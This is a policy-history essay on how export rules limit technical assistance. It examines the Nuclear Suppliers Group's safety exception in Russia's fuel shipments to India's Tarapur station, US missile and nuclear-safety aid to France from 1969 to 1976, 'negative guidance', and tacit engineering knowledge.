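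Some rules limit both the quantity and the type of information in a single sentence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common conditions for nuclear exports, does this for uranium enrichment plants. Under its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), suppliers should share the information needed for safe installation and operation "to the extent necessary without divulging enabling technology", a term that includes design and manufacturing know-how. Some facts are both necessary for safety and part of enabling technology. For example, an operator and anyone designing a copy both need to know the speeds at which a centrifuge's rotor shakes dangerously. The wording suggests that secrecy should take priority over safety in such a case, but the guidelines don't explain how to run the plant safely without that fact.

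### Safety only

A limit by purpose permits help that is meant to prevent accidents. It allows the drone patch because the engineers wrote it to stop drones from falling on people. If the recipient had asked for the same code a week after its enemy bought jammers, the purpose would be different, but an official who examined only the patch couldn't tell.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines contain a limit of this kind, and its members have argued over it. Since 1992, they have agreed to supply sensitive nuclear items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepts safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency, on all its nuclear material. A member may supply a state without such an agreement only in exceptional cases, when the transfers are "deemed essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and those facilities are under safeguards.

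The guidelines don't specify who makes that judgment. A supplier should inform the other members and, "if appropriate", consult them, but it doesn't need their approval. A separate provision supports suspending supplies to states that violate their safeguards obligations, but exempts transfers made under the safety exception. For every transfer, including these, the supplier should be satisfied that the transfer would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

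### Russian fuel for Tarapur

Russia used this exception to supply fuel to Tarapur, a power station on India's west coast with two American-built reactors. The United States had agreed in 1963 to fuel them with low-enriched uranium, but its supplies ended in 1980 because India's 1974 nuclear test had led Congress to pass stricter export conditions in 1978. France and then China took over. France later adopted the full safeguards requirement, and China didn't join the NSG until 2004. Tarapur was under safeguards, but some of India's other nuclear sites were not, so an NSG member could supply the station only under an exception.

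In October 2000, Russia and India signed an agreement under which Russia supplied 50 tonnes of uranium, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. Russia argued that the fuel was for the reactors' "safe operation", as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India* reported. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *India Tests Ballistic Missile, Receives Uranium from Russia* (2001), Russian diplomats apparently also argued that India's 1998 nuclear tests had made it a nuclear-weapon state in practice, so suppliers should apply looser controls. This slightly weakened the first argument, since a supplier responding to a real safety emergency doesn't need to reclassify the customer.

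Few members accepted Russia's case. The State Department statement *Russian Shipment of Low Enriched Uranium Fuel to India* (Reeker 2001) reported that the "overwhelming majority" had expressed strong concerns at a December 2000 meeting. The United States called on Russia to cancel the arrangement. A diplomat from an unnamed Western member told the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel* that if the reactors were unsafe, "then they shouldn't operate."

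The diplomat had found the weak point in the exception. Fuel left in a reactor for too long can become damaged and leak, so running a reactor on fresh fuel is safer than running it on old fuel, but a reactor that its owner has shut down doesn't need fresh fuel. Whether the shipment was "essential" for safety therefore depended on whether India was entitled to keep the station running. Russia assumed that it was, and the phrase "safe operation" arguably permits that assumption. But on that reading, the exception covers nearly any fuel for any ageing reactor.

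Russia delivered the fuel in 2001 despite the objections. Squassoni recounts that it halted further supplies in 2004, after other members protested strongly. In July 2005, however, President George W. Bush promised India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, that the United States would seek to open nuclear trade with India and would encourage other suppliers to consider providing fuel for Tarapur. On 27 February 2006 Russia told the NSG that it would resume supplies, reportedly citing the safety exception again.

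This time Russian officials contradicted one another. A spokesman for Rosatom, the Russian atomic energy agency, reportedly conceded on 14 March that the supply violated the guidelines, but defended it as necessary to avoid "over-burning of old fuel". Two days later, an unnamed Rosatom official denied any violation, according to Rediff's *Russia to supply N-fuel for Tarapur* (2006). India took the second view. In *Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs to questions* (2006), the Indian ministry's spokesman said that Russia had notified the group under the safety exception and that the fuel would provide "much needed electricity" to western India.

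The safety case was weaker than the officials made it sound. Frontline called it a red herring and pointed out that the reactors had just completed four and a half months of renovation and safety upgrades. India's nuclear regulator had cleared them to run for another five years. Sources in the company that ran the station told the magazine that the fuel from 2001 would last until 2008. Ordering early was sensible because India still had to turn the uranium into fuel bundles, but a station with about two years of fuel doesn't look like an exceptional case. The new consignment would keep it running for another four or five years after that.

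By late April 2006 Russia had delivered the fuel despite an American request to wait. A senior US official called the transfer an "irritant" and said Washington had asked India not to use the fuel yet, according to Dawn's *Russia rejects US plea to delay supply*. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said Russia had "clearly violated" the rules. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, argued that the United States couldn't plausibly tell others not to ship nuclear material to India while preparing to do so itself.

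The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that the NSG exempted India from the full safeguards requirement on 6 September 2008. Suppliers then no longer needed the safety exception to sell to India. Russia had stopped supplying Tarapur in 2004 and resumed in 2006 under the same exception, and the main change in between was American policy towards India.

The direct help to India's weapons programme was probably small. Inspectors watched the Tarapur reactors, and India reportedly couldn't enrich enough uranium to fuel them itself, so the shipments freed little enriched uranium for other uses. India gained about 320 megawatts of electricity, and other suppliers lost some of their leverage over India. They had hoped a fuel shortage would push India to accept full safeguards. Testing whether shipments were meant for safety couldn't have protected that leverage, even if everyone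 had applied the test honestly.

### Easy tests and useful tests

The tests that officials can apply most easily don't measure what donors mainly care about. An official needs the sales records to apply an object test and a list of the package's contents to apply an information test. Neither test requires any knowledge of jamming, and both would let the compiled drone patch through. A purpose test is even easier to pass, because the applicant only has to give a respectable reason and an official can seldom check whether it is true.

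An effect test comes closest to the donor's concern, but it is the hardest to apply well. An official would need to know how the drone behaved before the patch, where the recipient intends to fly it, what jammers its enemies own and whether its programmers could have fixed the bug themselves. A quantity test requires less information, because an engineer who understands the fault can often find a smaller repair without knowing the recipient's war plans. But even the smallest repair may add a lot of capability, for example if it fixes a leaking seal that has grounded a whole missile force.

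The American maintenance exemption is a reasonable compromise. It applies the easy tests to ordinary equipment and excludes a short list of items, such as missiles and hot sections, that officials must examine more closely. This works only if the list is right, and a donor that hasn't considered jamming won't think to include navigation patches. It may not notice the omission until the recipient's drones have flown through jamming.

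It also matters who applies the test. The NSG's principle that a transfer must not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons tests a transfer by its effect, and it applied to Tarapur like any other sale. But the guidelines leave each supplier to judge whether its own sale passes, and Russia judged that the Tarapur sale did.

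## US missile aid to France, 1969 to 1976

American presidents decided for themselves how much help to give France with its missiles, and they changed the limit several times. In 1964 the US government refused to give the French missile force any help. By June 1975 American experts could advise on the basic design of a missile that France had not yet deployed. The official purpose of the aid, to make the missiles more reliable, hardly changed during that time.

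### The ban and the French request

The White House set out the ban in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), or NSAM 294. In it, McGeorge Bundy, President Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, told agencies not to help France develop nuclear warheads or a national force to deliver them. The ban covered shared information, equipment sales, joint research and contacts between companies. It applied whenever these were reasonably likely to assist the French by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs". Bundy also wanted controls to prevent unintentional help.

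NSAM 294 set a strict test based on the effect of assistance, with no exception for reliability. A repair could affect timing by saving a year of work, or quality by making more missiles work. French officials later thanked the Americans for saving them time and money, both effects that NSAM 294 had been written to prevent.

In December 1969 the French armaments ministry asked the Pentagon directly for help with reliability, star-tracker navigation and re-entry vehicles. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's aide, was "appalled" that the Pentagon took a month to report this to the White House, according to the Wilson Center. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, suspended the contacts while his department studied the obstacles. Packard reported in *US/French Interchange in Area of Ballistic Missiles* (1970) that the main obstacle was NSAM 294.

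President Georges Pompidou visited Washington in February 1970 and acknowledged to Nixon that French missiles might not reach their targets, though he didn't quite ask for help. In March Kissinger asked Laird what the United States could offer and told him to follow "the President's decision to be forthcoming".

Laird was willing to help with reliability and with materials for re-entry vehicles, but he doubted that the US should share star trackers. Inertial guidance navigates by motion sensors alone, so any error in its alignment at launch persists through the whole flight. An error of 0.0001 radians, about six thousandths of a degree, puts the missile roughly 300 metres to one side after 3,000 kilometres. A star tracker corrects much of that error by sighting a known star during the flight.

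Laird feared that other governments would react badly if they learned that the United States had helped France target Soviet forces as well as cities. They would not interpret help with reliability that way. In *Assistance to the French Ballistic Missile Program*, Sonnenfeldt (1970) raised another concern, about French requests for support from American contractors.

Foster went to Paris in June 1970 to find out what the French needed. They asked for better fabrication techniques, more reliable solid-fuel engines, and re-entry materials more resistant to the effects of a nuclear explosion. Foster refused to discuss star trackers but left open the possibility of some help with inertial guidance for missile submarines.

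An interagency review then gave the White House a range of options: keep the ban, give "limited assistance", or prepare to "expand gradually to sensitive areas". Officials were thus considering a moving limit before they had given the French any substantial help. Sonnenfeldt complained that the review was weak on why the United States should help at all. He asked whether it wanted to bring the French up to the British level, bring the British down to the French level, or have both meet somewhere in between. Until that was decided, nobody could say how much help would be too much.

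### What the 1971 limit allowed

Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *Decisions on Military Cooperation with France*, recommended "a minimal response". He and Kissinger thought that a refusal would look like a rebuff, since the Americans had opened the missile talks. Nixon agreed, and Kissinger issued National Security Decision Memorandum 103 (NSDM 103) on 29 March 1971. According to the National Security Council, the memorandum required that missile help neither endanger American security nor give France a "distinct new capability". It also loosened restrictions on exporting advanced computers to France.

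The second condition was much weaker than Bundy's test. Under NSAM 294, officials had to ask whether the help would make a significant difference, while under NSDM 103 they had to ask only whether it would make a new kind of difference, so a large improvement to an existing missile could pass. American advice that raised the share of French missiles that worked from 60% to 85% would have failed the 1964 test and arguably passed the 1971 one.

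The two governments agreed on ground rules in June 1971. The French would send summaries of their technical problems, which ranged from propulsion to electrical connectors. The Americans would reply with advice, and experts would then meet to discuss it. This procedure kept the Americans from volunteering a whole design, but it let the French choose the subjects.

In early 1973 Laird listed the main areas of help as propulsion, hydraulics, electrical systems, "ignition safety procedures", materials, testing, checkout and quality control. Only the ignition procedures were clearly safety assistance in the narrow sense, since they presumably helped stop a rocket motor from lighting by accident. Most of the other help was reliability assistance.

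Testing and quality control are also hard to confine to one missile. A factory that learns to find cracks in its current missile's solid fuel can inspect the next missile the same way.

### The nuclear safety talks

A separate order, NSDM 104, authorised talks on nuclear weapon safety. France had broken off earlier talks on this in the 1960s and raised the subject again in 1970. The new talks caused less argument in Washington than the missile aid, but they took longer to begin because officials first had to brief the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear matters. The first meeting took place in June 1972.

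Foster wrote to Jean Blancard, the French armaments chief, setting out the procedures and systems that the two sides could discuss. Rogers sent the text to the embassy in Paris in *Military Relations with France* (1971). The Americans could not share Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, and the ban on the latter left them little room to discuss weapon safety.

The Americans could therefore explain the principles of permissive action links (PALs) but not their details. They could presumably tell the French that a coded lock should block the arming of a weapon, but could not show them how the lock connected to an American warhead. The French could use the idea, but they would have to design their own lock. According to the Wilson Center, a document from December 1971 suggests that the rule had a loophole that would let through some details of Formerly Restricted Data.

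The countries had held two conferences by early 1973. Laird reported no substantial problems in keeping to the guidance and thought both sides had found the exchange useful. But he reported that in the missile talks, the French had by then pressed for help well beyond the agreed limits. State Department officials judged that the French took a "conservative", or risk-averse, view of weapon safety.

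By March 1974 the Americans had lost some interest. Walsh told the new defence secretary, James Schlesinger, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Office of Strategic and Space Systems* that the United States had very little of technical value left to gain. The Americans were convinced that French safety designs and practices were adequate, and had done as much as the rules allowed to confirm this. The French believed their safety designs had benefited. They wanted more depth and wanted to add operational matters, such as training military personnel and keeping the two countries' missile submarines out of each other's way.

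Major General John Wickham, Schlesinger's military assistant, wrote on Walsh's memorandum, however, that French political authorities did not consider the work on safety and warhead handling particularly valuable. Both judgments could be right, because a safer warhead matters more to the engineers responsible for it than to a minister who wants a stronger deterrent. The American finding is also limited, because experts who could discuss only principles could check whether French practices sounded sensible but could do little to test the devices.

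### Where an existing missile ends

In July 1972 the French defence minister, Michel Debré, came to Washington. State Department officials heard that the French had given Foster a new list of requests, which included design help with the "next generation" of missiles, smaller warheads and the operation of missile submarines. They also heard that Foster had promised more than he should have. Laird then had to make sure there would be "no new departures", at least before the November elections.

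The French kept asking for help with hardening re-entry vehicles against nuclear effects and with penetration aids such as decoys, and for information on Soviet anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences. Laird held off these requests, but shortly before leaving office he told Nixon that the programme had gone about as far as the existing guidelines allowed. He proposed expanding it to include information on simulators that reproduce some effects of a nuclear explosion, the sale of small simulators, general hardening technology, and information on Soviet ABM systems.

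Nixon authorised all four on an interim basis. Kissinger passed the order to Laird's successor, Elliot Richardson, in March 1973 in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Laird had distinguished general hardening technology from "design specifics or design assistance", but he left that distinction out of his formal recommendation, and Kissinger left it out of the order.

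Hardening fit only loosely within a reliability programme. Suppose 85 of 100 missiles work and a defence destroys half of the warheads they carry, so 42.5 arrive. Perfect reliability would raise this to 50. If hardening cut the losses to the defence from a half to a fifth, 68 would arrive with no improvement in reliability. An official could still say that France had gained no "distinct new capability", because it could already fire missiles at defended cities.

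In May 1973 Foster raised the problem of limiting the aid with Blancard, in the same conversation in which he compared the French missiles with Polaris and Poseidon. He wrote in his account, which Sonnenfeldt later sent to Kissinger, that he worried the "seemingly open-ended" series of questions and answers might lead the two governments somewhere neither intended. French specialists seemed to be exploring every possible improvement for future missiles. Their questions could easily extend to multiple warheads, decoys and accuracy, even if nobody asked about these directly.

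Blancard replied that France had kept strictly to the agreement, including the restriction to current missiles, which had at times been a severe constraint. He said France planned to give its submarine missiles a new second stage, which the land-based missiles would later share, and to fit both with a new single warhead. A third group of nine missiles would bring the land-based force to 27. These changes would continue until about 1980. A new missile, probably with several warheads, would follow in 1984 or 1985.

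He proposed counting every missile before this last one as current. Foster called this "an excellent solution", and by September a Pentagon paper listed the missiles covered as the sea-based M-1, M-2 and M-20 and the land-based S-2 and S-3. The French described the S-3 as the successor to the S-2, so a programme for existing missiles now covered a replacement for one of them.

The list of names was easier to apply than a phrase such as "next generation", and it let the Americans concentrate on problems that France actually had. But France had based the limit on its own development plan. If it had moved an improvement from the next missile to the S-3, the limit would have allowed help with that improvement too.

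### The offers of 1973 and the pause

At Reykjavik on 1 June 1973, Nixon offered Pompidou American help for the French nuclear programme with no "political price" attached, according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. The new French defence minister, Robert Galley, brought a list of requests to Washington that summer, seeking help with multiple warheads, smaller and more powerful thermonuclear weapons, and underground testing.

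William Hyland, another Kissinger aide, warned in August that agreeing in principle to cooperate on warhead design and on multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile strike separate targets, was "clearly crossing a line". He had also found evidence that Americans had encouraged the request. An internal Pentagon document made it fairly clear that Americans had led the French to expect a favourable response, and the French could claim that the Americans had raised MIRVs first. According to the French list, Foster had suggested joint work on the payload of the M-4, a future submarine missile.

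According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that August, Kissinger told Schlesinger and Foster that the exercise was "totally cynical". He wanted to use the French to break the unity of the European governments, with which he was quarrelling, by offering Galley something that looked like a step forward but gave him nothing yet. His motives had little to do with reliability, though he also wanted any French deterrent to be a good one. Foster complained that however careful he was, the French later turned his words into an implied commitment.

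By September the two sides had tentatively agreed on six new areas: methods for analysing missile effectiveness, warning of attack, the feasibility of a French MIRV, underground testing, penetration aids, and "negative guidance" on warheads, meaning criticism of French approaches without offering an American design. Schlesinger told Galley that help with MIRVs still needed presidential guidance and that the Atomic Energy Act and the Non-Proliferation Treaty complicated any help with warheads. In *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (1973), Scowcroft told Kissinger that the Pentagon was uneasy about advising on warheads without a formal presidential decision.

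The Middle East war of October 1973 divided the two governments, and they quarrelled again at an energy conference in Washington in February 1974. Walsh reported in March that nobody had acted on any of the six new areas, though the older programme continued. He recommended holding back the new areas and warning the French that the missile and safety programmes might stop too. Wickham preferred to suspend everything at once. The Pentagon planned to hold off on new initiatives and freeze or slow the existing work.

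At a meeting in October 1973, French engineers informally suggested that the Americans act "essentially as a design partner", and in the autumn of 1974 they approached the Pentagon again about new and sensitive areas. In *Briefing Memorandum From the Counselor (Sonnenfeldt)*, Sonnenfeldt and Lord nevertheless advised that the two governments settle the political framework before any technical exchanges. They also noted that France had received some valuable help during the pause, mostly within the older limits.

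Pompidou died in April 1974. His successor, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, met President Gerald Ford on Martinique in December, and the Americans agreed to expand the programme. Kissinger still wanted to move slowly. In February 1975 he told Schlesinger that they had to "dribble this out" to look forthcoming while keeping control and leverage.

### The 1975 orders

The French had sent a new list of requests in late January. They asked for help with multiple warheads for the M-4, the vulnerability of French forces, warhead design and underground testing. France also wanted to test nuclear devices and re-entry materials at the American test site in Nevada.

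In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Ford that officials had set aside any requested topics that would require approval from Congress or might expose sensitive American designs or intelligence on Soviet forces. He noted that they could still help with most of the list. He no longer gave the prospect of a new French capability as a reason to refuse help, so the limits now did more to protect American law and secrets than to restrain French missiles.

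On 23 June 1975 President Ford, in *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger*, extended the NSDM 103 programme to "the new generation of French missiles", in particular the M-4. American experts could now advise on basic missile design, guidance, propellants, reliability, flight testing and hardening. They could also discuss penetration aids, ways to protect silos and submarines, and basic knowledge of material behaviour related to weapon design. The general ceiling on classified information rose from Confidential, its level in 1973, to Secret. The White House had to approve the agenda of every meeting.

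Ford said the aid was meant to improve the "operability and reliability" of the French nuclear missile forces and reduce their vulnerability. That fairly described some of the help, but it is an odd reason for advising on the basic design of a new missile. A missile without a finished design has no record of failures to correct, and advice that makes it more reliable also helps its designers finish it sooner. In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*, Rumsfeld estimated in 1976 that timely aid could save France up to three to five years.

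The order replaced the old limit, which was based on existing missiles, with one based on the type of multiple warhead. A missile with multiple re-entry vehicles (MRVs) releases several warheads towards the same general target, while one with MIRVs sends each warhead to its own target. Ford allowed enough help with MRVs to make each warhead a separate aim point for the existing Soviet ABM system. He forbade help that would give the French more flexibility in spacing the warheads and choosing targets.

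Even the permitted kind could make a large difference. Suppose a submarine fires 16 missiles at a city protected by 40 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. The defence could in principle stop every warhead if each missile carried one, but if each carried three, at least eight of the 48 would get through. France could then hit a city that it previously could not, which looks very much like a distinct new capability. The ban on MIRV help instead limited the number of separate targets France could attack.

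On the same day, Kissinger used *National Security Decision Memorandum 299* to bring help with underground testing under the nuclear safety programme. The order's stated aims were to make French underground tests safer and to persuade France to stop testing in the atmosphere. This had a real public benefit, because a well-contained underground test releases far less fallout than an explosion in the open air. But the order also permitted exchanges on instrumentation and on technology to improve the "efficacy" of the French tests.

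A state moving its tests underground needs containment to keep radioactive material in the ground and instruments to help weapon designers learn what happened in the explosion. The Americans could therefore hardly have achieved their aim with containment advice alone, and the safety programme they offered could also help France learn more from each test. Safety had not always been a priority for them. In August 1973 Foster had told Kissinger that it was to America's advantage for France to keep testing in the atmosphere.

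### French samples in Nevada

Ford's order also barred the Pentagon from exposing parts and materials from French re-entry vehicles to nuclear tests in Nevada. The Pentagon had accepted some samples months earlier, expecting permission, but had warned the French that it couldn't guarantee it. Schlesinger asked the president to reconsider in an unsigned paper of July 1975, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Schlesinger to President Ford*.

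The technical case was strong. Calculation alone could not give a designer enough confidence, since American materials had often turned out to be harder or softer than theory predicted. A test that October would produce the kind of X-rays the French most needed, and the United States planned no similar test for at least five years. Schlesinger's paper also argued that the exposure would involve no Restricted Data and no French warhead.

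Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, proposed in September to expose the material samples without telling the French. Kissinger initialled his approval. The two aides recognized that the French needed only a simple confirmation that the material was acceptable, and that an "overenthusiastic" Pentagon official could easily pass it on. A ban on sharing results gives little protection when the recipient needs only such a confirmation.

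By May 1976 Rumsfeld, now defence secretary, was listing the testing of re-entry vehicle material among the programmes under way. He suggested that Ford postpone discussing it with Giscard, but Ford decided to go ahead. The Ford Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1976) notes that Ford described "the nuclear testing" to Giscard but does not record what he said. Kissinger had approved an exception to the ban on exposing French materials less than three months after it began, but the ban on testing French nuclear devices stayed in place.

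### Leakage or political choice

The limit could have moved because technical contact gradually weakened it, or because American leaders decided to move it. Foster's warning about open-ended questions supports the first explanation, and so do two cases in which Pentagon officials got ahead of their instructions. Foster apparently promised too much in 1972, and the Pentagon took French samples before it had permission to test them. Once an official has raised a recipient's hopes, refusing becomes harder, and the recipient is in a stronger position to make its next request.

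These episodes are better evidence of eager officials than of secrets slipping out in conversation. Some apparent leaks also had approval from above. Vernon Walters, the American defence attaché in Paris, gave the French information on Soviet ABM systems before the March 1973 order, and Sonnenfeldt said this had already created "momentum". But when Debré asked Kissinger for such information in July 1972, Kissinger responded favourably. He advised against an official request because he might have to work around the bureaucracy.

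The documents support political choice more strongly than technical contact as the main force behind the programme. Nixon and Ford approved the main extensions after officials presented them with options, and Kissinger repeatedly described the aid as a source of leverage. The pause of 1974 is the most useful evidence. French engineers wanted more help than ever that year, so if technical contact had been the main force, the programme should have kept growing. Instead, the new areas stayed closed until a new French president had repaired relations with the United States.

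The sale of an advanced American computer for French weapon design followed the same pattern. In 1975 export officials were still citing the ban in NSAM 294 against the sale, four years after Nixon had begun to make exceptions to it. Ford and Kissinger told Giscard that August that the sale might be possible "in conjunction with a foreign policy success". In May 1976 Ford told Giscard he had made the decision but still had to sort out a problem with IBM, a competitor of the manufacturer.

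Engineers probably had more influence over the content of the extensions than over their timing. French specialists discovered what they needed next, American specialists told the White House what was feasible, and the president then chose from options both groups had shaped. The surviving papers may also understate leakage, because remarks at a test stand, unlike presidential orders, usually leave no record. Galley promised Schlesinger in 1973 that there would be "no written trace" of the assistance.

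### What held and what remains unknown

According to the published record, US aid stayed within three limits up to 1976. No president authorised the transfer of Restricted Data. The Americans never carried out their 1973 plan to assess a French MIRV, and Ford's order ruled out giving France information that would help it develop one. No French nuclear device went to Nevada for testing, though some French materials apparently did.

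The limits on warhead information and French devices were probably easier to keep because the White House could not relax them alone. Kissinger told Ford that help with warhead design or a French warhead test in Nevada would need a formal agreement and the approval of Congress. But the president could decide by himself what counted as an existing missile, and successive orders widened the category until Ford abandoned it. The MIRV limit is an exception, since Schlesinger believed the president had considerable legal freedom there. The limit may have survived because Congress was sensitive about MIRVs and officials could describe the forbidden feature precisely.

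The programme had no agreed end point. Rumsfeld asked for a full review in May 1976, and the 1975 orders stayed in force while officials worked on it. Later that year, McAuliffe complained that discussions with the French had restarted under White House guidance before the review was finished. The State Department's historians found no final version of the review.

French law closes records that could spread information about the design, manufacture, use or location of nuclear weapons, and the French papers on this cooperation are apparently unavailable. The published American documents don't show how often French missiles failed before and after the aid, or which parts of the M-4 drew on American advice. Outsiders also can't check Blancard's statement that French engineers applied what they learned only to current missiles. American officials had the same difficulty at the time, since they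 depended largely on the French to tell them what France was building.

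## What passes between engineers

The American orders on France mostly governed documents, hardware and broad topics. But an experienced engineer can help a colleague without handing over a design or a part. A designer can look at a foreign drawing and say that it won't work, and a technician who has fixed the same fault before can ask the question that reveals its cause.

### Negative guidance

American officials discussed the idea behind negative guidance, criticizing a design without providing an American one, at a meeting in August 1973. According to the State Department, Kissinger asked whether they could speed up French progress, and Foster said it would be best to look at the French designs without making a commitment. Kissinger added that Galley wanted to hear whether France was "on the right track".

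Kissinger put the idea to Galley two weeks later, at a secret meeting at his office in California. He said that where the Americans could not give information, they could "critique what you are doing" and say "That's the wrong way." According to the State Department's record, he compared this to a seminar in which the French would present three possibilities and the Americans would comment on each.

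The French mainly wanted this help with the trigger, the fission device that sets off a thermonuclear warhead. Galley said that France had tested two triggers and both had worked, so he had no obvious choice. By late September he was asking Schlesinger for help choosing among three approaches, and he ranked this above help with multiple warheads or missile hardening. He offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data in return for "negative advice". Scowcroft told Kissinger that help with the trigger would apparently save the French the most time and money.

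A Pentagon plan that Sonnenfeldt forwarded that month called for Foster to give the trigger advice himself, starting in mid-October. Later talks might extend to more general warhead problems. Similarly, the plan let an American team say which French approaches to decoys and other penetration aids it preferred, but required Schlesinger's approval before the team passed on any American technology.

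### Whether criticism is a transfer

Kissinger told Galley that critiquing the French programme would not require the approval of Congress. Galley asked about advice on choosing between two triggers, and Foster said he didn't think that would need approval either. They apparently reasoned that the Atomic Energy Act restricts the communication of American weapon data, and that an American who comments on a French design communicates none, because the French supply all the technical content and receive only an opinion.

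But the opinion is useful only because it draws on American weapon data. If French designers present three triggers and an American rejects two, they learn which one he considers sound, just as if he had named it. The act's definition of Restricted Data covers all information on weapon design, not just drawings. Kissinger also undermined the theory when he told Galley that "there are many ways to give you the information" and that the administration needed a position it could defend at home.

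Schlesinger was more cautious. He read part of the act aloud to Galley and said that the United States could "probably" give negative guidance without running into the legal issue, but that it was "a delicate matter". He also worried that people would object under the Non-Proliferation Treaty if France used the advice and then tested in the atmosphere, though he didn't consider this a major barrier. By February 1975 he was telling Kissinger that discussions of warheads raised legal problems, according to the State Department.

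Sonnenfeldt went further that year and told French officials that the act was an obstacle. In WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* (2011), the French analyst Bruno Tertrais concluded that Washington may have violated the spirit, and at times perhaps the letter, of American law on some nuclear issues.

### Whether France received it

The public first learned of negative guidance in 1989, when Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist, published "The Covert French Connection" in *Foreign Policy*. Ullman, who had interviewed more than 100 former officials, wrote that American officials had got around the atomic energy laws by helping the French perfect their warheads indirectly, a method Burr compares to a game of twenty questions.

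Ullman wrote that the cooperation "almost certainly has violated U.S. law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. The George H. W. Bush administration confirmed the cooperation but said it had always complied with the Atomic Energy Act. Ullman conceded that the exchanges had mostly avoided the actual design of nuclear weapons.

The declassified documents confirm that both governments discussed negative guidance, but they don't show that the Americans gave it. The French wanted a meeting on 10 October 1973 solely to discuss the trigger. The Americans postponed it, and the quarrel over the Middle East war then put Galley's new requests on hold. In August 1975 Giscard told Ford and Kissinger that it would help if they "could tell more to our people negatively". The French armaments chief, Jean-Laurens Delpech, believed that the White House had already approved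 the idea. According to the Wilson Center, Sonnenfeldt told one of Delpech's aides that the White House had promised only to look at the problem. According to the Wilson Center's summary of *Meeting with M. Conze of France, November 24, 1975* (1975), Sonnenfeldt told another French official that the US government had not authorised help with the trigger because it conflicted with the act.

Ullman's sources may have been describing a later period. They told him the collaboration was probably most intense under President Jimmy Carter, who took office in 1977, and few documents from those years are public. They could also have confused a plan with its execution, since they wrongly dated the start of the missile aid to 1973. But the written record has gaps too, given Galley's promise to leave no trace. Giscard mentioned the technique in his 1991 memoirs, which makes it harder to dismiss the story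 as a mistake by American officials. France probably received some negative guidance on warheads, but the White House apparently hadn't authorised it by the end of 1975.

### What a few answers are worth

Suppose a laboratory has eight possible approaches to a problem. Only one works, and the laboratory needs a full-scale trial to check each. If it tries them in random order, the working one is equally likely to come anywhere from first to eighth, so finding it takes (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5 trials on average.

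An adviser who knows which of eight approaches is right can identify it for a laboratory with three yes-or-no replies. The laboratory asks whether the right approach is among the first four, then asks two more questions that each halve the remaining group. With 64 approaches, testing them one at a time would take 32.5 trials on average, but six replies would be enough.

Three yes-or-no replies contain three bits of information, less than a computer normally uses to store one letter of text. But they save the laboratory an average of 3.5 trials, not counting the one that works, which it still has to carry out. If each trial takes six months and costs $20 million, the average saving is 21 months and $70 million. A rule that limits how much information a donor shares can therefore leave most of the value of that information unrestricted.

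Kissinger's version was less efficient, because an American would reject approaches one at a time. Rejecting one wrong approach out of eight reduces the average from 4.5 trials to 4. With three approaches, as in the French case, two rejections leave only the right one and save one trial on average. This figure may understate the help, because it assumes that a trial shows clearly which approach is right. Two French triggers had already passed their tests, so Galley might not have been able to choose between them even after further tests.

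A recipient can't settle some questions through its own trials. Blancard told the Americans that he feared spending a great deal on decoys and chaff (clouds of radar-reflecting material) without ever having definite proof that they worked. France could not test them against Soviet defences, but advice from a country that knew more about those defences could take the place of that test.

The recipient can't check a bare answer without running the trial it hoped to avoid, so it has to trust the adviser's honesty and judgement. An American designer might reject an approach because it was unsound, or only because his own laboratory had never used it. Kissinger warned Galley that American experts sometimes couldn't resist saying they knew best.

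The answer is also useful only if the right approach is already on the recipient's list. France's work on the hydrogen bomb in the 1960s is an example. Billaud, a physicist who had directed the French weapon design laboratory, recounts that his colleague Michel Carayol wrote a short paper containing the key idea in April 1967. Few people took it seriously, and Billaud did not react positively either. That September the programme's managers scheduled tests of Carayol's design and two rival designs for the following summer.

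Sir William Cook, a British physicist, then helped the French concentrate on the right design by confirming it, and they tested it successfully in August 1968. Two years before Carayol's paper, the same confirmation would have been useless because the French had no such design. Cook gave them a reason to believe in the design before the test, but it is hard to say how much time he saved them, since they already planned to test it.

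### Knowledge that documents leave out

Much of what engineers know is harder to write down than a yes or no, and sociologists call this tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes a definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, in which explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy impersonally. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. For example, a baker who can feel when dough is kneaded enough may be unable to write instructions that work for a beginner.

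The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser in the early 1970s. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that none had succeeded using published articles alone. The successful builders had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Talking to someone who knew about the laser but had never built one was not enough.

Collins also found that experts weren't always aware of what they knew. A scientist could build a working laser without realising that the length of certain electrical leads affected whether it worked. He would then have no reason to mention the leads in an article, but a visitor could copy them by looking at his equipment.

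MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made a similar argument about bombs in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, after interviewing American weapon designers. The designers used computer programs to predict how a weapon would behave, but the programs were approximations, and deciding when to trust them took judgement. New designers developed that judgement over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped for a generation, nuclear weapons would in a sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to rediscover part of the craft.

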